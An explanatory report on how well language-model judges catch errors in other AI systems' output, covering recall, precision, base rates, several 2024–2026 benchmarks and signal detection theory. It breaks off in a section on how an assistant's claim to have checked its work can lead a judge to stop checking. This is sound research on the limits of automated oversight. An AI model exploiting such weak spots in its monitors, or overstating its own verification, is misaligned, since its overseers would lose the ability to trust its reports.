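# Recall and precision in LLM error detectors, and what missed errors mean for automated oversight

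## What do recall and precision mean for a model that looks for errors?

An LLM error detector is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that receives another system's output and reports whether, or where, it contains errors. Researchers also call such a model a verifier, a critic or a reviewer; this report uses *judge*. The output can be an answer to an exam question, a mathematical proof, a change to some code, a scientific paper, or the log of what an AI agent did on a computer. A judge can raise a false alarm by flagging sound work, or miss an error by passing faulty work. Recall is the share of the real errors that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

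Recall and precision both matter for scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. People cannot read everything such systems produce, or always understand what they do read, so they leave much of the checking to judges, and a person may never see the errors a judge misses.

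### What a judge receives and what it returns

In the simplest setup, the judge gives one verdict on one output. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) gave each judge a task and a model's response, and asked for a label, error or no error, with an explanation. Other researchers ask for more detailed verdicts. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave judges olympiad-level mathematics problems with solutions written by leading models and divided into numbered steps. Each judge reasoned in writing, then gave a yes or no for every step. In a variant, it returned only the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave judges whole mathematics papers and asked for a list of the places where the argument fails. For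 a smaller set of research proofs, each item on the list had to quote the faulty passage and state the objection.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding assistant. The reviewer writes comments on code, and it can search the whole code base and run the code. Most earlier reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding text. OpenAI found that a model with the wider access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A recall figure therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, its tools and the material it received.

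Developers use judges to filter answers, review code and train models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studies a filter in which one model keeps sampling solutions until a second model accepts one. As of October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) a day. In training, the judge's verdict can serve as the reward, so its mistakes affect what the model learns.

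### Four outcomes and one example

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and 5% of them contain an error. This share is called the base rate. A judge reads every output. It has a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the error-free outputs.

| | Judge flags the output | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | 200 caught errors | 300 missed errors | 500 |
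| Output is sound | 190 false alarms | 9,310 sound outputs passed | 9,500 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

Recall, from the top row, is 200 ÷ 500 = 40%. The false alarm rate, from the row below, is 190 ÷ 9,500 = 2%. Precision, from the first column, is 200 ÷ 390, or about 51%. A person who checks all 390 flags finds a real error about half the time but misses the 300 faulty outputs that the judge didn't flag. Lowering the judge's threshold, the level of confidence required to flag an output, raises both recall and the false alarm rate.

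A false alarm rate of 2% sounds small, and yet nearly half the flags are wrong, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If only the base rate changes, the same judge's precision drops to about 17% when 1% of the outputs contain an error and rises to about 99% when 80% do. Test sets can have error rates that high because researchers who build them often look for work that is full of mistakes. Between 62% and 81% of the responses that Kamoi and colleagues collected contained an error, depending on the task and the model that wrote them. On the set with the most errors, a judge that flagged responses at random would have a precision of about 80%. Precision figures from such a test do not apply to everyday work in which errors are rare.

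Recall is calculated only from the outputs that contain errors, so it does not depend on the base rate in this way. It can still change with the kind of errors those outputs contain. If the new errors are subtler than the old ones, recall falls even though the judge and its threshold stay the same.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the most familiar score for a yes-or-no decision, is the share of all verdicts that are right. The judge in the example is right about 200 faulty outputs and 9,310 sound ones, so its accuracy is 95.1%. A judge that never flags anything is right about all 9,500 sound outputs, so its accuracy is 95.0%. If the first judge's false alarm rate were 2.2% instead of 2%, it would still catch 200 errors, but its accuracy would be 94.9%, lower than that of the judge that never flags anything.

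The same thing happens with real judges. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge the final answers of two small models on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.2% on the weaker model's answers and 73.0% on the stronger model's, even though its recall on wrong answers fell from 58.3% to 34.4%. Accuracy rose because GPT-4o accepted most of the stronger model's answers, and most of those answers were right. The published rates imply that the stronger model was right roughly three quarters of the time, against roughly a third for the weaker model.

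Two other summary scores are common:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and comes to about 45% in the example.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and the share of sound outputs that the judge passes: (40% + 98%) ÷ 2 = 69%, against 50% for a judge that never flags.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using balanced accuracy to choose a judge. In one example, they compared two judges of safety violations on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 were violations. One judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms; the other missed 36 and raised 69. The judge that missed more had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and higher F1, but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). Whether it is the worse judge depends on the job. Collot and colleagues want to compare how often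 different models misbehave, and they show that the relevant measure for this is recall minus the false alarm rate, which ranks judges exactly as balanced accuracy does. Someone who must deal with each flag by hand, or who cannot tolerate a single miss, has other priorities.

Two very different judges can also have the same balanced accuracy. A judge with a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 60% scores 69%, the same as the judge in the table, but on the 10,000 outputs it would miss 10 errors and raise 5,700 false alarms. Reporting both recall and the false alarm rate is therefore more informative than reporting any single score.

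### Which outcome counts as "positive"

Both measures come with a vocabulary of "true positives" and "false negatives", and there the literature is a trap. Here "positive" always means "contains an error", much as a positive medical test means that the disease is present. Barkallah and colleagues use the word in the same way. Many other researchers do the reverse and count correct work as positive, which is natural enough if one thinks of the judge as approving good answers. The names then change places:

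| Quantity | Name if "positive" means "contains an error" | Name if "positive" means "correct" | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors flagged | Recall, true positive rate | True negative rate | 40% |
| Share of errors missed | False negative rate | False positive rate | 60% |
| Share of sound outputs flagged | False alarm rate, false positive rate | False negative rate | 2% |
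| Share of sound outputs passed | True negative rate | Recall, true positive rate | 98% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | Precision | Negative predictive value | 51% |
| Share of passed outputs that are sound | Negative predictive value | Precision | 97% |

A paper could therefore accurately report "recall 98%, precision 97%" for the judge that catches two out of five errors.

Pandit and colleagues count correct work as positive, so the "TNR" (true negative rate) column in their results is recall on errors. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines a false positive as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, which is a missed error. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents, likewise uses "true positive rate" for the share of correct cases that pass.

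*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training, reports an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics for rule-based answer checkers, which are ordinary programs that compare a final answer with a stored one. Recall here is the share of correct answers that the checkers accept, not the share of errors they catch. They accept about nine correct answers in ten and wrongly reject the rest, often over notation or formatting.

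A reported rate of missed errors may also have a different denominator from recall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports 168 false positives, which here are missed errors, from a language-model judge on 500 mathematics answers. It gives the rate as 33.6%, which is a share of all 500 answers, both right and wrong. Calculating recall would require knowing how many of the 500 were wrong.

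"F1" has more than one meaning. ProcessBench, an earlier test of judges on mathematics, uses it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct work and accuracy on incorrect work, which does not include precision. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula but call it "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion. For the judge in the example, the ordinary F1 is about 45% and the balanced F1 is about 57%.

### Whole responses, single steps, single issues

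The example counts each output once, as either sound or faulty. But a proof has many steps and a program may have several bugs, so researchers must also choose what to count, and the choice changes recall a good deal. Pandit and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, on one set of 200 solutions, GPT-5 flagged 78.7% of the wrong steps, flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions, and named the first wrong step in 62.7% of them.

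Recall is higher on whole solutions than on individual steps because a flag on any step counts as flagging the solution. The false alarm rate is higher for the same reason. GPT-5 wrongly flagged under 6% of the correct steps but 14% of the fully correct solutions. Longer outputs give a judge more chances both to catch an error and to flag something correct.

Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier error, so one early mistake can produce five or six wrong steps, and a judge that flags the mistake and the steps that depend on it gets credit for each one. Barkallah and colleagues therefore report several measures alongside step recall, including coverage, which is the share of flawed proofs in which the judge flags every wrong step, and the average number of false errors per proof.

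When the judge returns free text, recall and precision are usually measured per issue. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper on an OpenAI model that criticises code, contractors rated whether each critique caught a bug specified in advance, whether it left out any clear and severe issue, and whether it included imaginary bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to get higher ratings for what they caught, because they touch on more points. Per-issue recall therefore means little without a count of the false issues, which requires a complete list of the real ones. For their research papers, Barkallah and colleagues had only the errors that the papers' own authors later disclosed. A flag on a real but undisclosed error counted as false, so their precision on those papers is a lower bound.

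Scoring by whole response also hides whether the judge found the actual error. If a proof breaks down at step 6 and the judge objects only to step 2, which is fine, scoring by response counts a caught error, while scoring by step counts one miss and one false alarm. GPT-5's recall of 62.7% on first wrong steps came from a prompt that asked for that step directly. Pandit and colleagues also derived the first wrong step from GPT-5's step-by-step verdicts, and the balanced accuracy they report for this method implies a recall of about 68%. In roughly a quarter of the flawed solutions, then, GPT-5 flagged something, but the first step it flagged was not the first wrong one. In some of these cases it will have missed the original error and caught a later consequence, which is still useful to a person reading the flag, and in others it will have flagged a flawed solution by luck.

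A judge can even point to the right place and give a bad reason. Kamoi and colleagues read the explanations of five judges by hand and found that the open-source models often reasoned wrongly even when their label was correct. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better but were still not reliable. Those models, tested in 2024, are now old, but the measurement problem remains because most tests check only the label or the location. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that location is a proxy. Their one test that also checks the reason has just 16 proofs, with 24 errors that expert referees described.

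A judge can also label a claim correctly using a check that is too shallow to trust on other claims. Liu, Rao and colleagues point out in *When Verification Fails* (2026) that people who build tests for scientific claims usually make a claim false by changing its most conspicuous element, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A judge that checks only that element gives the same verdicts on these claims as one that checks every part. The less thorough judge may have excellent recall on the test, but it will still pass a claim whose error is anywhere else.

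## How many real errors do model judges catch?

In 2024, researchers asked leading language models whether another strong model's answers contained errors, and the models usually failed to flag the faulty ones. In October 2025, the best judge caught almost four in five wrong steps in competition proofs, and in 2026 a newer judge caught about half of the errors that mathematicians had found in research-level proofs. These were all natural errors, which a model or person made in the course of ordinary work. Other researchers plant errors, and a judge's recall on these seeded errors depends heavily on how the researchers choose them.

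### Short answers in 2024

Kamoi and colleagues wanted errors on which careful readers would agree. Earlier tests often asked about qualities such as the relevance of a summary, where people differ, or used artificial tasks such as sorting words. For their own test, ReaLMistake, they had two models do three tasks:

- write a mathematical word problem that meets a list of requirements, and solve it;
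- check every piece of information in a claim against a passage of evidence;
- answer a factual question from memory, or reject it if it rests on a false premise.

The two models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the 900 responses, spending about six minutes on each response, and a second annotator verified every label. Twelve models then judged the responses. Kamoi and colleagues gave each judge four differently worded prompts and averaged the results. The table shows recall on the errors in GPT-4's 420 responses, with precision in brackets.

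| Judge | Word problems | Fact checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 48.0% (94.4%) | 6.8% (100%) | 11.5% (79.9%) |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 59.5% (88.9%) | 11.9% (95.0%) | 12.6% (88.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% (94.9%) | 38.6% (78.2%) | 26.4% (74.9%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3% (73.0%) | 83.2% (62.4%) | 79.3% (65.2%) |
| Flagging at random | 62.1% (62.1%) | 62.9% (62.9%) | 62.1% (62.1%) |
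| Human experts | 81.8% (100%) | 95.5% (95.5%) | 86.4% (95.0%) |

On fact checking, the June 2023 GPT-4 caught about 6 of the 88 faulty responses. It was judging its own work, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because the January 2024 version did little better and Claude 3 Opus, from a different company, still missed more than 60% of the errors. The experts saw only 35 responses per task, so their percentages correspond to 18, 21 and 19 errors out of 22. They also came from the group that wrote the labels, so their scores partly measure how much trained annotators agree with one another.

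On fact checking, Llama 2 70B flagged 83% of the faulty responses, a far higher recall than GPT-4's, but its figures imply that it also flagged roughly 85% of the sound ones. Despite the high recall, its flags therefore carried no information about which responses were faulty.

Across the twelve judges, Kamoi and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, had higher precision and lower recall. Listing "error" before "no error" among the permitted answers raised recall by 16 to 27 points on average across the twelve judges, but the strong judges' recall hardly changed. The weaker models may have flagged freely and often wrongly, but caution doesn't seem to explain the stronger models' low recall, since a prompt that nudged them towards flagging should then have helped. Majority votes did not improve detection,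 whether over repeated runs of one judge or over several judges.

Recall also depended on which model made the errors. The January 2024 GPT-4 caught 86.9%, 54.8% and 62.1% of Llama 2 70B's errors on the three tasks, far higher shares than it caught of GPT-4's errors. On fact checking, its recall was more than four times as high for Llama 2 70B's errors as for GPT-4's. Recall measured on a weak model's errors can therefore badly overstate the share of a strong model's errors that the same judge will catch.

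### Competition proofs in 2025

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, tests stronger judges on harder work. Its 80 problems come from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a judge cannot just compare a final answer with a memorized one. Three leading models of that year wrote the solutions: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues kept 200 of these solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total.

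The 52 annotators, most of whom had graduate degrees, took about 90 minutes to grade a solution, and three rounds of review followed. They marked a step wrong if it was false, relied on an earlier error, or claimed more than the argument supported. The final count was 780 wrong steps and 1,080 right ones.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, and the seven below show the range. The paper reports the first two columns of figures in other terms. Precision can be calculated from those figures and the counts of wrong and right steps.

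| Judge | Recall on wrong steps | False alarm rate on right steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83% |
| o3 | 62.3% | 4.9% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 82% |

GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy of the 29 judges, at 86.5%. It differed from the lowest-scoring judges almost entirely in recall. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B marked nearly every step as correct, and most of the few errors they flagged were real. This reverses the pattern of 2024, when weaker judges flagged too much and stronger ones too little.

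Precision is above 80% for every judge in the table partly because 42% of the steps are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, GPT-5's precision would be about 42%.

Some of the gap in recall comes from how long a judge reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B do not produce the long reasoning that the other five do. When Pandit and colleagues switched gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5% to 74.6%. But Claude Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the wrong steps even with its reasoning mode on.

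On a problem from the 2023 Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. The annotators failed the step because equality at one point does not make two polynomials identical. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the unproved generalisation. Steps like this contain no calculation error, so a judge has to notice what the argument leaves out.

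Scores on older tests did not predict performance on Hard2Verify well. ProcessBench, which uses easier problems and solutions from weaker models, asks a judge to find the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, had a balanced F1 of 78.3% on ProcessBench and 37.3% on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0% to 2.5%, naming the first wrong step in 2 of Hard2Verify's 158 flawed solutions.

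### Self-checking, and whether checking is easier than solving

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, so Pandit and colleagues could compare how each model judged its own work and the work of the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it, though the difference was small for GPT-5. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, so its false alarm rate was about twice as high on GPT-5's solutions as on its own.

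The evidence on missed errors is less clear. Gemini had its lowest recall on its own errors, which Pandit and colleagues connect with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also had its lowest recall on Gemini's errors, so those errors may simply have been harder for any judge to spot. All three judges did best on the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers, which produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. As with ReaLMistake, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the work.

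Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. This matters for scalable oversight because, if checking is easier, a weaker and better-understood model could check a stronger one. For each problem, they compared a model's solve rate, the share of steps it had written correctly, with its verification rate, the share of those same steps on which it later agreed with the annotators. The verification rate was higher for nearly every problem. They are somewhat optimistic about this result and suggest that a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

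However, comparing a judge's verification rate with its solve rate is an easy test to pass. A judge that marks every step correct agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are correct, so its two rates are equal even though it has checked nothing. To do better, it only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it flags. Over all 200 solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 341 wrong steps and flagged 27 correct ones, so it would pass easily despite missing 439 wrong steps.

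In the same paper, the judges' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, which counts against the optimistic view. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some baseline solving ability. Size alone did not determine recall, since gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, caught 57.3% of the wrong steps, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. A direct test of the optimistic view would hold the writer constant and measure recall for judges that cannot solve the problems themselves.

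### Published papers

A judge checking a research paper has much more to read than one checking a competition solution, and often only one known error to find. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 errors. They drew on a collection of withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers post problems in published work. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it from the paper alone. The papers date from 2024 or later, cover ten fields, and average about 12,900 tokens (words or parts of words) of text and 17.5 images. Thirty-two of the errors led to retraction and the rest to a correction.

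Son and colleagues gave ten models the full text and images and asked each to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as a hit only if its location was right and a second model confirmed that it described the same problem as the known error. They ran each model eight times and averaged the results. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, at 21.1%, with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1% and a precision of 3.1%, and no other model's recall exceeded 6.0%.

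Those averages combine different kinds of error. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated figures, such as an image that appears twice as if it showed two experiments. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once, but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. On the 48 errors that a reader can detect without the figures, o3's recall in a single run was 34.6%. Its overall recall of 21.1% is therefore a poor estimate of its recall on a pure mathematics paper, and an even worse one for a cell biology paper.

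The precision of 6.1% means that about one flag in sixteen matched a labelled error. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as false, which understates precision if the labels are incomplete. To check for this, domain experts reviewed the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two withdrawn papers and found only one real error missing from the labels, a wrong unit. Some false flags were sophisticated. One of the two papers, on the geometry of configuration spaces, had a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both models objected only to a section that the gap did not affect, and o3 rejected a correct use of a standard theorem in that section.

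A much higher figure for part of this material appeared in 2026. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of a set of SPOT errors in one call. This was their baseline for the Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper among several coordinated calls. They print the figure in the same table as o3's 21.1% but warn that the two are not directly comparable, for these reasons:

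- **The errors are different.** Jayaram and colleagues kept only equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, 29 in all, from 26 papers. That removes the duplicated figures, on which o3 scored nothing. On SPOT's figure-free errors, o3 was already at 34.6%.
- **The grader is more lenient.** SPOT's grader, as Jayaram and colleagues describe it, wanted the keywords of the labelled error. Theirs accepted any description that was logically equivalent, and one of them audited each grade by hand.

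Jayaram and colleagues credit the rise to both the newer model and the new grader, but without o3's results on the same 29 errors under the same grader, we can't tell how much each contributed. The set is also small, and finding 16 of 29 errors is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The 2026 model's training data may also have included some of these papers or their withdrawal notices. Even so, almost none of the models that Son and colleagues tested a year earlier would have reached a recall near half in a single call.

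### Seeded errors in conference papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoided the shortage of documented errors by inserting their own. They started from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. A model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each paper, listed its main claims, and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. The model then threw out errors it considered too easy to find. Finally, a fresh copy of the same model searched the altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found.

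The final set had 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Gemini altered 448 of them and GPT-5 altered 265. Five judges read the finished PDFs. For each paper, a judge could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and scored a hit if any overlapped the planted error.

| Judge | First passage only | Top three | Top ten | Median passages returned (GPT-5's errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
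| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 leads Gemini by 19 points with ten passages and by under 4 points with three. Much of the lead therefore comes from returning more passages, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine of the ten allowed and Gemini returned four. Someone who checked everything GPT-5 returned would read about 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of those passages might point to real flaws already in the papers, but the test cannot count these as correct.

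Because of the filtering, the 39.1% is recall on errors that had already escaped one strong model. At the last filtering step, Xi and colleagues report that GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors it had planted, or 53%, and Gemini found 47% of its own. Those conditions were easier, since the model had the paper's source text and knew that someone had broken a claim, but the reported recall would surely have been higher without the filter. The filter also lowers a judge's recall on the errors it planted itself. With ten passages, GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own. This gap results from the design, so we can't infer from it whether GPT-5 is blind to its own mistakes.

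Graduate-level researchers examined 59 planted errors from each model and accepted 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's as real scientific errors, so faulty test items explain only a small part of the misses.

Human reviewers also have low recall on errors in papers. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

### Research mathematics in 2026

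Barkallah and colleagues built two tests from research-level mathematics. They compared a plain judge with their proposed method, which rewrites a proof into separate parts before checking it. Only the plain judge's results bear on recall here.

To build ArxivMathGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues searched the revision notes that mathematicians attach when they replace a preprint. They looked for papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors admitted to a flaw in a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. In one note, the authors reported that their proof of Lemma 5 was incorrect because they had overlooked an equation, and that they no longer knew whether the main result held. Barkallah's team narrowed down the candidates with a text search and a small model, then checked them by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. The judge only had to name the location of the error.

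GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read each paper eight times. Barkallah and colleagues counted an error as caught if any of the eight runs flagged it. The model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and it also raised several flags per paper that matched no known error.

With the same model and the same rule, eight runs caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Since the judge and the number of runs were the same, the drop from 90% to 60% on research papers comes from the material and how it is scored. Hard2Verify solutions are divided into numbered steps, and four in ten steps are wrong, often because they rest on the same earlier mistake. In a research paper, the judge must find one faulty lemma among many pages and may need to know the surrounding theory to recognize the error.

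FirstProofGradingBench is smaller but also checks the judge's reasons. It draws on First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no leading model could solve when the project released them. Four AI systems attempted the second batch, and two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt. Barkallah and colleagues excluded one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, which contained 24 distinct errors.

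The judge was GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, with web access and a fuller prompt than most plain judges get. Its prompt included instructions to check definitions, confirm that cited results applied, and look for counterexamples. A separate step first checked that the proof addressed the assigned problem. In one run, the judge caught about 13 of the 24 errors, a recall of 54%, with a precision of 76%. With so few errors, the true recall could be between about 35% and 72%. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided which of the judge's flags matched that list, so the judge, the labels and the scoring are not fully independent.

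Extra runs added almost nothing to GPT-5.5's recall on these proofs, which suggests that it missed largely the same errors each time. The misses on SPOT were less consistent. There, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in an average single run and 37.8% in at least one run out of four. (The 18.4% and the recall of 21.1% come from different ways of averaging the same runs.)

### Where recall is still low

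| Task | Judge | Date | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's short answers, three tasks (ReaLMistake) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 2024 | 48.0%, 6.8%, 11.5% | 94.4%, 100%, 79.9% |
| Steps of competition proofs (Hard2Verify) | GPT-5 | October 2025 | 78.7% | 91% |
| Steps of competition proofs (Hard2Verify) | GPT-4.1 | October 2025 | 14.1% | 85% |
| Steps of competition proofs (Hard2Verify) | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | 2026 | about 90% | – |
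| Published papers in ten fields (SPOT) | o3 | 2025 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, lenient grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 55.2% | – |
| Seeded errors in machine-learning papers (FLAWS) | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 2025 | 39.1% | – |
| Mathematics papers (ArxivMathGradingBench) | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | 2026 | about 60% | low |
| AI proofs of research problems (FirstProofGradingBench) | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 54% | 76% |

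A dash means there is no single precision figure to go with the recall. The precision figures cannot be used to rank the judges, because the share of faulty work differs between tests and some label sets are incomplete.

The best judges now catch most of the wrong steps in competition proofs and raise few false alarms, whereas the judges tested in ReaLMistake in 2024 generally had low recall. Cheaper models that answer without much reasoning still have low recall. GPT-4.1 came out a year after the ReaLMistake study and missed 86% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, so a developer who picks a judge for its speed and price may get recall as low as that of the 2024 judges.

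For whole papers and research-level proofs, the judges of 2026 miss between 40% and 50% of the known errors. That is a large improvement on SPOT's original results, even after allowing for differences in subset and grading, but a paper that passes such a judge could easily still contain an error. The strongest judge in SPOT also found none of the duplicated figures, and the newer results on mathematics don't show whether this has changed.

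Recall is harder to determine for other kinds of work, because researchers often publish a combined score. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 4,496 model responses for consistency with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found about a quarter misaligned. The judge reached a weighted F1 of 89.8%, a score that averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. A judge can reach that score with much lower recall, because the aligned responses dominate the average. For example, if a quarter of the responses are misaligned, a judge with a recall of 68% and a false alarm rate of 2% would also score about 90%, while missing almost a third of the misaligned responses.

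The newest judge in the table is GPT-5.5, and later models may well score higher on all of these tests. Their recall in actual use may not rise as fast, because the models they check are improving too. In both ReaLMistake and Hard2Verify, judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. A new judge's high score on errors from last year's models therefore doesn't establish how many errors it would catch in the work of current ones.

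## Why do model judges miss errors?

A judge can miss an error because it cannot tell the faulty output from a sound one, or because it detects signs of an error but flags only outputs it rates as almost certainly faulty. These problems need different remedies, and recall alone doesn't show which of them a judge has. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes the two problems.

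### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a judge gives every output a suspicion score and flags any output that scores above a threshold. The scores of the correct outputs form one bell curve, and those of the faulty outputs form another, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and it does not depend on the threshold. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge does no better than chance.

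*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a language model's decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. For a judge they become:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. It is positive when the judge flags only on strong evidence and negative when the judge flags readily.

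The judge from the first example has a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Its d′ is −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.8, and its c is about 1.15, which means its threshold is strict. With a threshold loose enough to wrongly flag 20% of the sound outputs, the same judge would have a z(recall) of 1.8 − 0.84 = 0.96, or a recall of about 83%. On the 10,000 outputs, it would miss about 85 errors instead of 300 and raise 1,900 false alarms instead of 190.

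The Hard2Verify results of Pandit and colleagues can be used to distinguish the two problems. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 43.7% of the wrong steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 78.6%, but their d′ values work out to about 1.8 and 2.0. Most of the gap in recall comes from their different thresholds. At Gemini's false alarm rate, Claude Sonnet 4 should reach a recall of about 73%. GPT-4.1 has a d′ of only about 1.0, so its recall at that false alarm rate would be about 44%.

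These predictions assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which their widths differ. If the faulty outputs' scores are spread 25% more widely than the sound outputs' scores, the example judge reaches 76% at the looser threshold instead of 83%. A developer can't work out the widths from a single pair of rates, and has to measure the judge at several thresholds to find them.

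Developers can move a judge's threshold with instructions. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's code reviewer guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most certain, breaking issues to sharing as many findings as possible. As the guidelines loosened, the reviewer's recall rose and its precision fell. They deliberately chose a fairly strict setting, so some of the reviewer's misses result from that choice. Access to the whole code base probably made the reviewer more sensitive, since a looser threshold alone would normally have lowered precision.

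### How an account of the work moves the threshold

Judges often receive an output with an account of how the system produced it. Developers worry that a judge will read "I verified every requirement" and stop checking. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* by having five language models accept or reject another assistant's recommendation on 19 tasks.

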